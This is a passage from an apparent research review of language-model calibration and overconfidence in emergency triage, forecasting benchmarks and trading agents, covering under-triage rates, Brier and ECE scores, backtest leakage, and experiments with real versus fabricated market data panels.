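| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8%, 78.0% | 25.1%, 8.0% | 4.2%, 14.0% |
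| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3%, 61.9% | 31.3%, 2.5% | 15.4%, 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in the multiple-choice and conversational formats, but its under-triage rate was twice as high in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest multiple-choice accuracy, so a company that chose its patient chatbot by that measure would pick it, even though its under-triage rate more than tripled in conversation.

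In emergencies, replies often opened with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and later listed the reasons to go to the emergency department. A grader has to decide how much the later part counts, as in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study. The judging model's grades matched those of human graders on 75% to 84% of a sample of replies, while two human graders agreed with each other on 73%.

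Linzmayer and colleagues also studied 217 cases on which the physicians disagreed. They asked each model the same question five times and compared the spread of its answers with that of the physicians' ratings. No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers generally varied less.

This comparison is weak evidence that the models are overconfident, because asking one model five times is more like asking one physician five times than like asking five physicians. A physician who gives the same answer every time may still regard the case as a close call. The physicians' ratings were also more spread out by design, because physicians could choose two adjacent levels while the models had to choose one.

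Another test suggests that a model can describe uncertainty that its choices don't show. GPT-5.4 read the physicians' conflicting ratings and explained why they disagreed. Across 20 of the most ambiguous cases, a reviewing physician rated its explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average but agreed with its final choice in only ten. A direct test of overconfidence would ask the model for the probability of each triage level before it sees any ratings.

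### Triage as a conversation

Triage nurses learn about a patient piece by piece, and a good nurse revises the first impression. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tests whether models do the same. The researchers used language models to turn 425 hospital records into nurse-patient conversations, and two clinicians wrote another 50. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned an ESI level after the opening exchange about the patient's main complaint and again at four later points.

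The researchers measured agreement with the correct level by weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they read the completed hospital record. They scored lower at every point in the conversations and improved little, if at all, after the opening exchange. Their answers depended mostly on the opening complaint, since deleting that exchange changed the results at every later point until the researchers restored it, while deleting later parts made almost no difference.

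In another run, the models could wait for more information before committing to a level. Most committed after seeing a quarter or half of the conversation that followed the opening exchange. Three expert clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 simulated conversations, each clinician scored at least 0.887, while the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295. Early commitment can't explain the whole gap, because the models also did poorly when they had to answer after the full conversation.

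The study measured probabilities for the four models whose token probabilities the researchers could read. At each point, they calculated the log score for the correct level, which should fall as useful evidence arrives. Instead, it rose by 0.74 to 1.82 over the conversation. Increases of that size divide the probability of the correct level by about 2.1 to 6.2, so a typical probability of 40% would have dropped to between 19% and 6%.

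If a model assigns more probability to a wrong triage level as the conversation continues, its log score will get worse while its agreement with the correct level stays the same. The results fit this explanation, amplified confidence, but don't prove it, because the log score can also get worse when a model that started with the right answer becomes less confident in it. Comparing average confidence with accuracy at each point in the conversation would distinguish the two.

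Several features of the test limit what it shows about real triage. Most of the conversations were simulated, although those written by clinicians produced a similar pattern. The models' reasoning modes were off in the main runs, but turning them on did not remove the plateau and made four of the six models worse. The correct levels also came from ESI labels rather than patient outcomes.

### Agreement with physicians on 39,375 visits

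The Greek study by Nedos and colleagues used real visits, and far more of them. Of the seven models tested, DeepSeek matched the physicians' ESI level most often, in 59.4% of visits, and Grok least often, in 34.2%. All seven tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians had.

The models also predicted whether each patient needed admission. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the patients whom physicians admitted and about 76% of those they didn't. Qwen 3 identified 79% and 57%, respectively. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients but correctly classified 85% of the others. It had leaned slightly towards over-triage when it assigned ESI levels, so a model's caution on one task may not carry over to a closely related one.

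The models answered only yes or no on admission, so the study measured their errors but not their confidence. If the researchers had asked for a percentage, they could have used the same records to measure how well the models' confidence matched the physicians' decisions.

### When models state their confidence

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots for a confidence rating with every triage level. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6% were "high". The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence "high" each time.

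The ratings therefore gave no warning of the most dangerous mistakes, but this doesn't show that the chatbots were more confident when they were wrong. If 95.6% of ratings are high whether or not the answer is right, 23 independent errors will all have high ratings about one time in three (0.956 to the power of 23). The ratings also can't show how large the overconfidence was, because "high" doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

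In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked how certain they were of each answer, as a percentage. Accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 91.1%, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

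The average ECE across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A single figure for medicine as a whole would hide that difference. However, Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and the models got the fewest questions right in social and preventive medicine, so the hard-easy effect may explain much of the difference.

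Fewer studies test probabilities for triage itself. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each action on a list, with four general models that wrote out their probabilities. The researchers report no relationship with TypeSafe AI and no outside funding. At 135 points in 62 cases, each model divided its probability among four actions: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care.

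The Brier score here sums the squared errors across all four actions, so giving each action a probability of 25% scores 0.75. In the last row of the table, the probabilities are the same for every case and equal how often each action was correct in a separate set of cases.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Needs for more information recognised (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.3% | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 |
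| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Base rates | 35.6% | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 |

Gemini's Brier score was worse than the 0.75 it would have got by giving 25% to every action. Moving each of its probabilities halfway towards 25% would therefore have improved its score, which is a sign of overconfidence. With only 62 cases, though, the difference could be due to chance. Jev had the lowest (best) Brier score, but its log score was slightly worse than that of the base rates (1.371 against 1.347), probably because of a few very confident mistakes.

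The last column shows errors at the 37 points where the correct action was to ask for more information. The models usually recommended care instead. When You and colleagues asked Jev directly whether it had enough information, it said it needed more at 36 of those 37 points, but also at 54 of the 98 points where it had enough. The direct question made Jev far more cautious, but its probabilities were no more accurate than always predicting the base rate (Brier scores of 0.212 and 0.199 respectively, where lower is better).

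Calibration was better on an easier task. You et al. also gave the models 453 health conversations and asked them to judge whether the person needed emergency care immediately, only under certain conditions, or not at all. Accuracy was between 70% and 81%, and the ECE was between 0.069 and 0.136, close to the range on the exam questions. Difficulty seems to matter more than whether the task is an exam or triage. An ECE doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Both sets of correct answers were also reference labels, not patient outcomes.

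### Forecasts checked against what happened to patients

Ay and colleagues scored GPT-5.5 Thinking's forecasts against patient outcomes in a study of a brain complication after a burst aneurysm. The patients were already in intensive care, not at triage, but the results show what this kind of scoring can reveal.

In the 201 patients whose outcome the panel could classify, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.75, depending on the day, and two intensive care specialists had AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.76. The model's Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.189. The complication occurred in 29.9% of patients, so forecasting that rate for everyone would have scored 0.210, which gives the model a skill score of 0.10 to 0.13. By day 5, the model modestly overestimated the risk.

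The model called 3% to 12% of the patients who developed the complication "low risk", depending on the day, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. It missed fewer complications because it called only 22% of all patients low risk, compared with about 40% for the specialists, not because it ranked patients better. Calling fewer patients low risk also led to more false alarms.

Besides the probability of the complication, the prompt asked for the model's confidence in its own estimate. This confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes, averaging 74% to 75% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. It also varied much more than the probabilities, which stayed nearly the same when the researchers repeated the prompts. About a quarter of the predictions with confidence of 75% or higher were wrong. That error rate is close to what 75% confidence should mean, so the main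 fault was poor discrimination, not greatly inflated confidence. A clinician would have reason to read the estimated risk but ignore the stated confidence.

### Overconfident or only inaccurate?

The evidence that models make triage errors is much stronger than the evidence that they are overconfident about them. The results of the ChatGPT Health study, AcuityBench's clear cases and the Greek comparison don't show whether the models were certain of their mistakes or nearly undecided. The psychiatric ratings and Ay and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that a model's rating of its own confidence often fails to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A study by You and colleagues found large calibration errors on hard triage decisions, but the sample was small and the errors were measured against reference labels.

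All these studies used written cases or past records. Nedos and colleagues call for prospective studies that measure patient outcomes when models take part in triage. To show whether a model is overconfident, such a study would also need to record, before treatment, the probability the model assigns to a defined outcome.

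## What do tests of trading and forecasting show?

Forecasting questions are designed to have an outcome that can be compared with the agent's confidence, whereas most triage studies have no patient outcome to use. In Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, one question posed on 1 July 2026 is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The event is precisely defined, and the national statistics office settles the question on 13 August. The forecast can't change the answer, which is published whatever the agent decides. A model whose training data ends before the answer is published can't have memorised it.

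Many of these questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%, so evaluators can also compare the agent's forecast with the market's, which is hard to beat.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions closed in October and November 2025, and about 60% concerned sports, politics or entertainment. The models could not search for news. The prompt told them to be calibrated and asked for a yes-or-no answer and the chance of "yes" on a scale from 0 to 100.

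| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score | ECE | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.227 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.339 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.347 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.433 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |

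The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so forecasting 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Only Claude beat that score, and Nel concludes that the other four models were worse than an uninformed guess.

The last two columns cast doubt on that conclusion. A model that answers "no" should give a number below 50, but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and did so only once. It was probably stating its confidence in its answer. If so, a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". When GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more, the event happened 34% of the time, but the model's answer was right 72% of the time. If we read its numbers as confidence in its answers, the published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25, close to the base rate's 0.24. Three other models seem to have made the same mistake, but less often. Claude, the only model to beat the base rate, mostly used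 the scale as instructed.

The finding of overconfidence still holds. The table's average confidence counts an answer of 10 as 90% confidence in "no", so the misreading barely affects it. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for all five models, by 4.5 percentage points for Claude and 16 for Qwen.

Nel also concludes that extra reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting and had the worst scores. But Nel did not test any model both with and without extra reasoning, and the misread scale accounts for much of GPT-5.2's poor result. GPT-5.2 was slightly less overconfident than Qwen when measured by confidence minus accuracy.

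### Better scores in 2026

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a similar method on a larger sample of about 1,500 questions that closed after June 2025 on the prediction market Polymarket. The models again saw only the question, and all four Claude models beat the base rate.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) let agents research 1,417 questions from October 2025. Their benchmark, BTF-2, includes millions of web pages saved at the time, so the agents could search without seeing later news. The table compares skill scores against the base rate. The base-rate scores for BTF-2 were calculated from the published components of Murphy's decomposition.

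| Test and model | Could it search? | Brier score | Base rate's score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.227 | 0.240 | 0.06 |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| BTF-2, Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.131 | 0.199 | 0.34 |
| BTF-2, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.151 | 0.198 | 0.24 |
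| BTF-2, Grok 4.20 | Yes | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.18 |

Calibration was also fairly good on BTF-2. The reliability part of the Brier score was 0.005 for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. Grok had the best reliability (0.003) but the worst Brier score, because it was the least able to separate events that happened from events that didn't.

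FABench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers newer models and had eight agents research 287 questions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. A perfectly calibrated agent whose 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's result is no clear sign of miscalibration. Claude's ECE is harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

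On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, the best agents forecast about as well as the market price. Without search, every model did worse than the market. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four models made similar forecasts for the tournament's 104 matches and none beat the bookmaker, although their calibration differed sharply. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that Metaculus's team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025.

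### Agents that are too cautious

FutureSearch, the company behind BTF-2, reports several cases of underconfidence in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*. In one, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that turnout usually rose by a factor of 1.22 in the general election, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than two million people voted. In another, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might pass a ceasefire resolution but gave it an 8% chance, and the resolution passed within weeks.

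These cases come from an expert review of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they don't show that the agent was underconfident on average. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 8% of the events it gives an 8% chance will happen, and a search for its worst forecasts will find them. The experts judged that 24 of the 130 forecasts involved a significant reasoning error, and retreating from a good analysis to a cautious guess was only one kind. The review also found an overconfident forecast, in which the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by about 5%. Liptay and colleagues describe the agents' calibration curves across the whole benchmark as sagging, which suggests that events happened somewhat less often than forecast.

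Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster* a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right. They correct this by moving the system's final forecasts towards 0 or 100%. One such correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%.

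Part of that caution may come from combining forecasts. If one agent finds the decisive news and forecasts 95%, while another misses it and forecasts 50%, their average is 72.5%, which is too low given that news. But the same kind of correction doesn't always help averaged forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the √3 correction slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. In the Metaculus review, a fitted correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A fitted correction can move forecasts in either direction, so the gain shows that the bots were miscalibrated but not that they were too cautious.

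### Why the benchmarks disagree

The use of newer models accounts for only part of the difference between KalshiBench and the later results. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same evidence and prompt, the newer model's Brier score was 0.009 better. But Li and colleagues found no significant improvement between successive Claude models, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

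Agents' scores also depend on the type of question. On FABench, their average score was slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% for culture and weather, but much better for health. Share prices may be even harder to forecast. Aggarwal's models, which forecast prices over ten trading days, scored worse than the base rate and tended to give higher probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen than to those that did. An agent's calibration on elections is therefore weak evidence about its calibration on trades.

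How an agent gets its evidence also has a large effect on its calibration, even with the same model and questions. Searching lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models on FABench. On BTF-2, replacing the agents' own research with prepared summaries raised the reliability part of the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.005 to 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.010 to 0.026 for GPT-5.4. Search and the misread scale therefore seem likely to explain more of the gap than model generation does.

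The agents in these tests retrieved news and reference pages, not their own past cases. The closest evidence on using past cases comes from the Metaculus review's survey of 39 bot makers. About a third of the prize winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already closed, and none of the non-winners did. But the winners differed from the non-winners in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the past questions helped.

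### Why profit is not calibration

Most trading studies report only profit, which doesn't reliably show whether an agent's confidence was justified. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 60% chance, the market price is 50 cents and the agent's forecast is 90%. The agent's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But if it buys one contract, it pays 50 cents for something worth 60 cents on average. An overconfident agent can therefore make money as long as it picks the right side and keeps the bet small.

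Conversely, Gu and colleagues report that every agent on one leaderboard lost money, although several forecast better than the market. That leaderboard comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), whose trading rule is to buy the "yes" contract whenever the agent's probability is above the price, and "no" otherwise. Under that rule, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same trade at a price of 50 cents, so the return can't distinguish them. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed one set of saved forecasts under different rules for choosing and sizing trades, and the returns differed.

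### Backtests on past prices

A backtest runs an agent through past prices as if each day were new. It costs little to run and can cover many years, but the results are often too favourable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, cites an earlier review in which trading agents beat their strongest rivals by 15% to 30% in annualised return. Each result came from a single short period with arbitrarily chosen dates.

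*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested such strategies over 20 years and more than 100 stocks. According to Ren and colleagues, earlier studies had used three to eight stocks over a few months. The advantages reported in those studies largely disappeared in the longer test. It also avoided survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that we now know did well. An agent that buys today's largest technology companies in a 2015 backtest will look skilful even if it chooses among them at random.

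The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. The aggression in falling markets resembles overconfidence, but it is evidence only about the size of the bets. The agent may have estimated the probability well but used a poor rule to turn it into a position.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

In a backtest, a language model can already know what happened next because it read about the period in training. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, a model cited Covid-19 as a risk when it read companies' earnings calls from 2019. Telling the model to ignore what it knew about later events didn't help. In another study, models recalled exact values of share indices and economic statistics from before their training cutoff, but none from after it.

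The survey gives several estimates of how much this inflates results. Two of the estimates in the table use the Sharpe ratio, which is how much more an investment returns than a safe asset, divided by how much its return varies.

| Test | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agents in *Profit Mirage* | Ran past the training cutoff | Sharpe ratio fell by 51% to 62% |
| FinMem, an early trading agent | Ran past the training cutoff | Return fell by about 72% |
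| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Trained only on text from before each year tested | Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for unrestricted models |
| FinCAD | Corrected for the model's memory as it answered | Inflated returns fell by up to 67.1% |

The first two comparisons also change the market period, so harder market conditions could explain part of the fall. The ChronoGPT comparison keeps the period fixed. It suggests that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent forecasting ability was genuine. The share could be higher because the restricted model may also have been weaker for other reasons. The size of the leak depends on the task, and a related study found only a modest effect when models predicted the next day's returns from news.

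Search results can also leak information about later events, because a search engine may rank an old page highly due to those events even if the page doesn't mention them. Wang and colleagues tested how much their agents gained from searching an archive that held only pages saved before the forecast date. The archive gave about four fifths of the improvement from full web search, so leaked pages can't explain most of the gain.

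A case store leaks when it holds cases from after the decision date. Suppose an agent opens a ten-day trade on 1 March. In a backtest that has reached 5 March, the trade may already be stored as "long, +4%", although nobody knew the result until the middle of the month. A filter based on opening dates would miss this leak, so the program has to check when the result became known. It must also hide any reflection written afterwards. The measurements in the table concern the model's memory, so they don't show how much a leaking case store adds.

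Either kind of leak can hide overconfidence. If an agent states 90% confidence in a backtest and remembers enough of the period to be right 90% of the time, it looks perfectly calibrated. If it still states 90% on new prices but is right only 55% of the time, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points, which the backtest did not show.

### Removing the leak

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training ends, but this leaves too short a period for reliable conclusions, according to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026). The paper introduced FinCAD, a method that allows longer backtests. FinCAD prompts the model to recall what it learned in training about a company and date, then subtracts the effect of that memory from the probabilities the model computes for its answer.

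Another approach, which *Agentic Trading* calls blindfolding, hides asset names and dates. This is imperfect, because a study in the survey by Ren and colleagues found that models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) guards against future information in the data rather than in the model's memory. Its agents collect their own data and build their own backtests, and ordinary programs fail any run that uses information from after the cutoff.

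Researchers can also look for signs that the answers leaked into a model's training data. FutureSearch did this for Claude Opus 5, whose training ended in May 2026, close to the dates of the questions in FutureSearch's latest benchmark. The model got none of five questions about that month's events right, including one about who won the Kentucky Derby. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that closed soon after its training ended than on other questions, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models. These results make a large leak unlikely. Liptay and colleagues found signs of a leak in Claude Opus 4.7, which appeared to use later information when answering their older questions.

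### Simulated trading on new prices

Simulated trading on prices that appear after a model's training ensures that the model can't have memorized them, and it risks no money. The results depend heavily on the period and on what the models are compared with. Ren and colleagues describe DeepFund, in which one of nine models made money over 24 trading days while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 6.9%. Losing money in a falling market doesn't show that a model traded badly, and with nine models trading for only five weeks, the one that made money could easily have been lucky.

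StockBench shows how easily the results of such comparisons can change. Its first version reported that most models failed to beat buying and holding the same shares. The revised version reports that most models did beat that strategy, which returned only 0.4%.

Success in one market may not carry over to another. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 earned the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets, a loss the survey attributes to over-reaction. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran four agent designs on live share and cryptocurrency prices and found that the design affected results more than the underlying model did. With the same model, some designs took large risks and others were cautious, so a model's calibration on forecasting questions may be a weak predictor of how much risk an agent built on it will take when trading.

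### Real money

Real trading adds fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the difficulty of finding someone to trade with. Three tests from 2025 and 2026 used real money.

| Test | Length | Result | What the agents stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | One short season | Most of six models lost money | Trade, size, borrowing and confidence |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | Six models lost 16.0% to 30.8% | Trade and size, with optional reasons |
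| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | Four weeks | The same six lost 1.1% on average | Trade and size, with optional reasons |
| Gu and colleagues' trial, Kalshi | 26 days | One model gained 80.3% | Probability, from which a formula set the size |

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model $10,000 to trade on Kalshi and let it make a trading decision every 15 to 45 minutes. The natural baseline for the models' losses is holding cash, which would have lost nothing. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, and the losses would probably have varied more without that limit. Models that searched more did no better. The models stated no probabilities, so it is unclear whether the losses came from overconfidence, fees or a poor choice of markets.

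The large gain in the trial by Gu and colleagues came from a Gemini 3 agent that turned $200 into $361. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets and won only 51% of the time, so its profit depended on a few large wins. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%. The researchers present the trial as a test of whether their betting formula works in a real market, and say it can't establish a reliable advantage.

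### Does poor calibration lose money?

Of the three real-money tests, only Alpha Arena and the trial by Gu and colleagues recorded both confidence and trades. Ren and colleagues report that stated confidence did not track performance in Alpha Arena. This suggests poor discrimination, but a short season with six models provides too little data to measure calibration. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested whether agents lose money because miscalibration affects the size of their positions.

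The larger experiment by Gu and colleagues comes close to such a test. They simulated several ways of betting on 94,453 saved forecasts by 18 models, using the market prices at the time and the eventual outcomes. One method made each bet proportional to the gap between the forecast and the price. Another used the Kelly rule, which sizes bets as if the forecast were the true probability. For four of the five leading models they list in detail, the first method made a profit of 7% to 39% of the money staked, while the Kelly rule lost essentially everything. For the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, the Kelly rule produced a huge gain, but the margin of error was so wide that the result means little.

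The researchers attribute the Kelly rule's failure to its sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. Since the forecasts and outcomes were the same under both methods, the losses came from how the rule turned those forecasts into bets. The researchers assumed that the simulated bets didn't move prices, and they tested event contracts, not shares. A direct test of their explanation would use earlier questions to develop a calibration correction, apply it to the forecasts for later questions, and measure how much it reduces the Kelly rule's losses on them.

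## Does the agent respond to evidence or to its appearance?

A record of forecasts and outcomes can reveal overconfidence but not its cause. To test whether the evidence an agent sees makes it overconfident, researchers can keep the question the same and either remove the evidence or replace it with evidence that is made up or about something else.

### Market questions that nobody can answer

The most detailed test of this kind is Aggarwal's ten-day share-price study. Aggarwal gives each of the 12 models the role of an analyst's assistant, who can answer a client's question with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. The prompt includes a warning that a search can't return information about the future. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment and treats declining as the correct choice.

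The argument depends on the questions being unpredictable. In theory, short-term price movements are close to a coin flip, because traders have already acted on what they know. Aggarwal checked that rises and falls were about equally common in the pool of candidate questions, then chose a test set with equal numbers of each. The models couldn't have memorized the sealed outcomes, which all occurred after the models were trained.

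The 40 share-price questions are better described as very hard to predict than as provably unknowable. Because the test set is balanced, a model can't beat chance by always predicting a rise, but another method might. When the models gave a probability other than 50%, they got the direction right only 35.6% of the time, so betting against them would have worked 64.4% of the time. That may be a coincidence, since share prices tend to move together and the 40 questions may contain far fewer independent outcomes.

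Aggarwal asked the models the 40 questions with increasing amounts of evidence. With no data, the models committed in 6.5% of decisions. When they saw the current price and the price ten trading days earlier, they committed in 14.8%. The full panel added standard indicators calculated from past prices and trading volume, and a label for the state of the market, such as "BEAR_VOLATILE". With the full panel, the models committed in 54.0% of decisions, 48 percentage points more than with no data (95% interval 44 to 51).

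These figures measure how often the models were willing to make a forecast, not how confident they were. A model that answers "50%" has given a sensible forecast, but Aggarwal counts it as a commitment. If we count only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the commitments were therefore cautious forecasts, though a client might still have acted on them.

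### Real and fabricated panels

The panel could have encouraged the models to answer because it seemed informative or because it looked professional. To find out which, Aggarwal ran another experiment with 24 asset-date pairs. In one version, six indicators came from an earlier date for the same asset. In another, every number on the panel came from a different date, adjusted to be consistent with one another. The models had no way to detect the change.

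| Panel shown | Commitment, all 12 models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Short panel, real numbers | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full panel, real numbers | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full panel, six indicators from another date | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full panel, every number from another date | 36.8% | 40.3% |

The prompts in the first row, which Aggarwal describes as having no panel, still included the price, its change over the past week, one indicator and the trading volume. The experiment therefore compares a little real data with a lot of real or false data. But in a smaller experiment with seven models, commitment was 0% with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

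The fully fabricated panel produced almost the same commitment rate as the real one (difference −0.8 points, 90% interval −4.5 to 2.7). Aggarwal treats the two rates as equivalent because the interval lies within five points of zero, but chose that margin after seeing the result. The average also includes models that never changed their behaviour, which pulls the difference towards zero. When Aggarwal left out the five models that made the same commitment decision every time, the interval for the panel with six false indicators widened to between −3.6 and 5.4 points. A repeat with 48 new combinations of asset and date gave a difference of 2.6 points (−0.7 to 5.9).

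A model that responds equally to real and fabricated data may still be using the content. A good triage nurse would also act on false vital signs that suggested shock. The result matters here because even the real panel should have contained almost no information about the future price, so neither panel was a good reason to stop declining.

The models also seem to have used the numbers. When they made a forecast, they agreed with one another about the direction 90% of the time, generally following the recent trend. The numbers probably influenced the direction a model forecast for the price, while the size of the display influenced whether it made a forecast.

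### Which models were affected?

The effect in the second experiment came almost entirely from Anthropic's three Claude models. Moving from the short panel to the full real one raised the commitment rate from 4.2% to 62.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 0% to 45.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed at least 88% of the time whatever they saw, which accounts for nearly all of the 24.5% in the first row. Two other models responded weakly, and four never committed. One of those four, Qwen3.7-plus, gave unreadable output three-quarters of the time, and Aggarwal counted those outputs as not committing.

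Claude models were not always the most affected. Aggarwal also asked about cryptocurrency prices, sports matches and rain ten days ahead. When those questions came with the fullest panels, both OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, committed every time, while Opus committed 86.1% of the time and Haiku never committed.

Across all 12 models, commitment rose from 9.4% with the bare question to 34.7% with the fullest panel for cryptocurrency, from 4.2% to 36.8% for sports, and from 9.1% to 55.7% for rain. The rain result is the weakest evidence that models respond to appearance, because the panel included a probability from real weather models, which have some skill at forecasting ten days ahead. A model that repeated that probability may have been right to do so. Aggarwal had no outcomes for the rain or sports questions, so we can't check.

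### Controls that rule out simple explanations

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't read the panels or answered every question. To test this, Aggarwal asked questions that the cryptocurrency, sports and weather panels did answer, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of the 864 questions and made only one error in 859 answers, so they could clearly read the panels. But because they declined nothing, this control doesn't show that they could tell which questions to decline. Testing that requires both questions the panels answer and questions they don't.

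Another control used the original 40 questions but showed a full panel for a different asset, with the dates changed to match. Commitment fell to 3.5%, below the rate for the bare question. This suggests that a panel has to seem relevant, as well as look professional, to make the models commit. But the mismatch was easy to notice, so Aggarwal also needed fabricated panels for the same asset.

Aggarwal also calculated what trivial strategies would score. One measure was the share of unanswerable questions a model declined minus the share of answerable questions it declined. Always declining scores 100 − 100 = 0, and always answering scores 0 − 0 = 0, so neither strategy looks like good judgment. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly pairs a task that an agent should complete with a version that it should refuse or question, and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. According to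 Aggarwal, the best of 17 models handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly.

Aggarwal dropped another measure, the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones, after the same check revealed a flaw in it. The target was 42, but an agent that always declined would score 50 (75 − 25), because 216 of the test's 288 questions were unanswerable.

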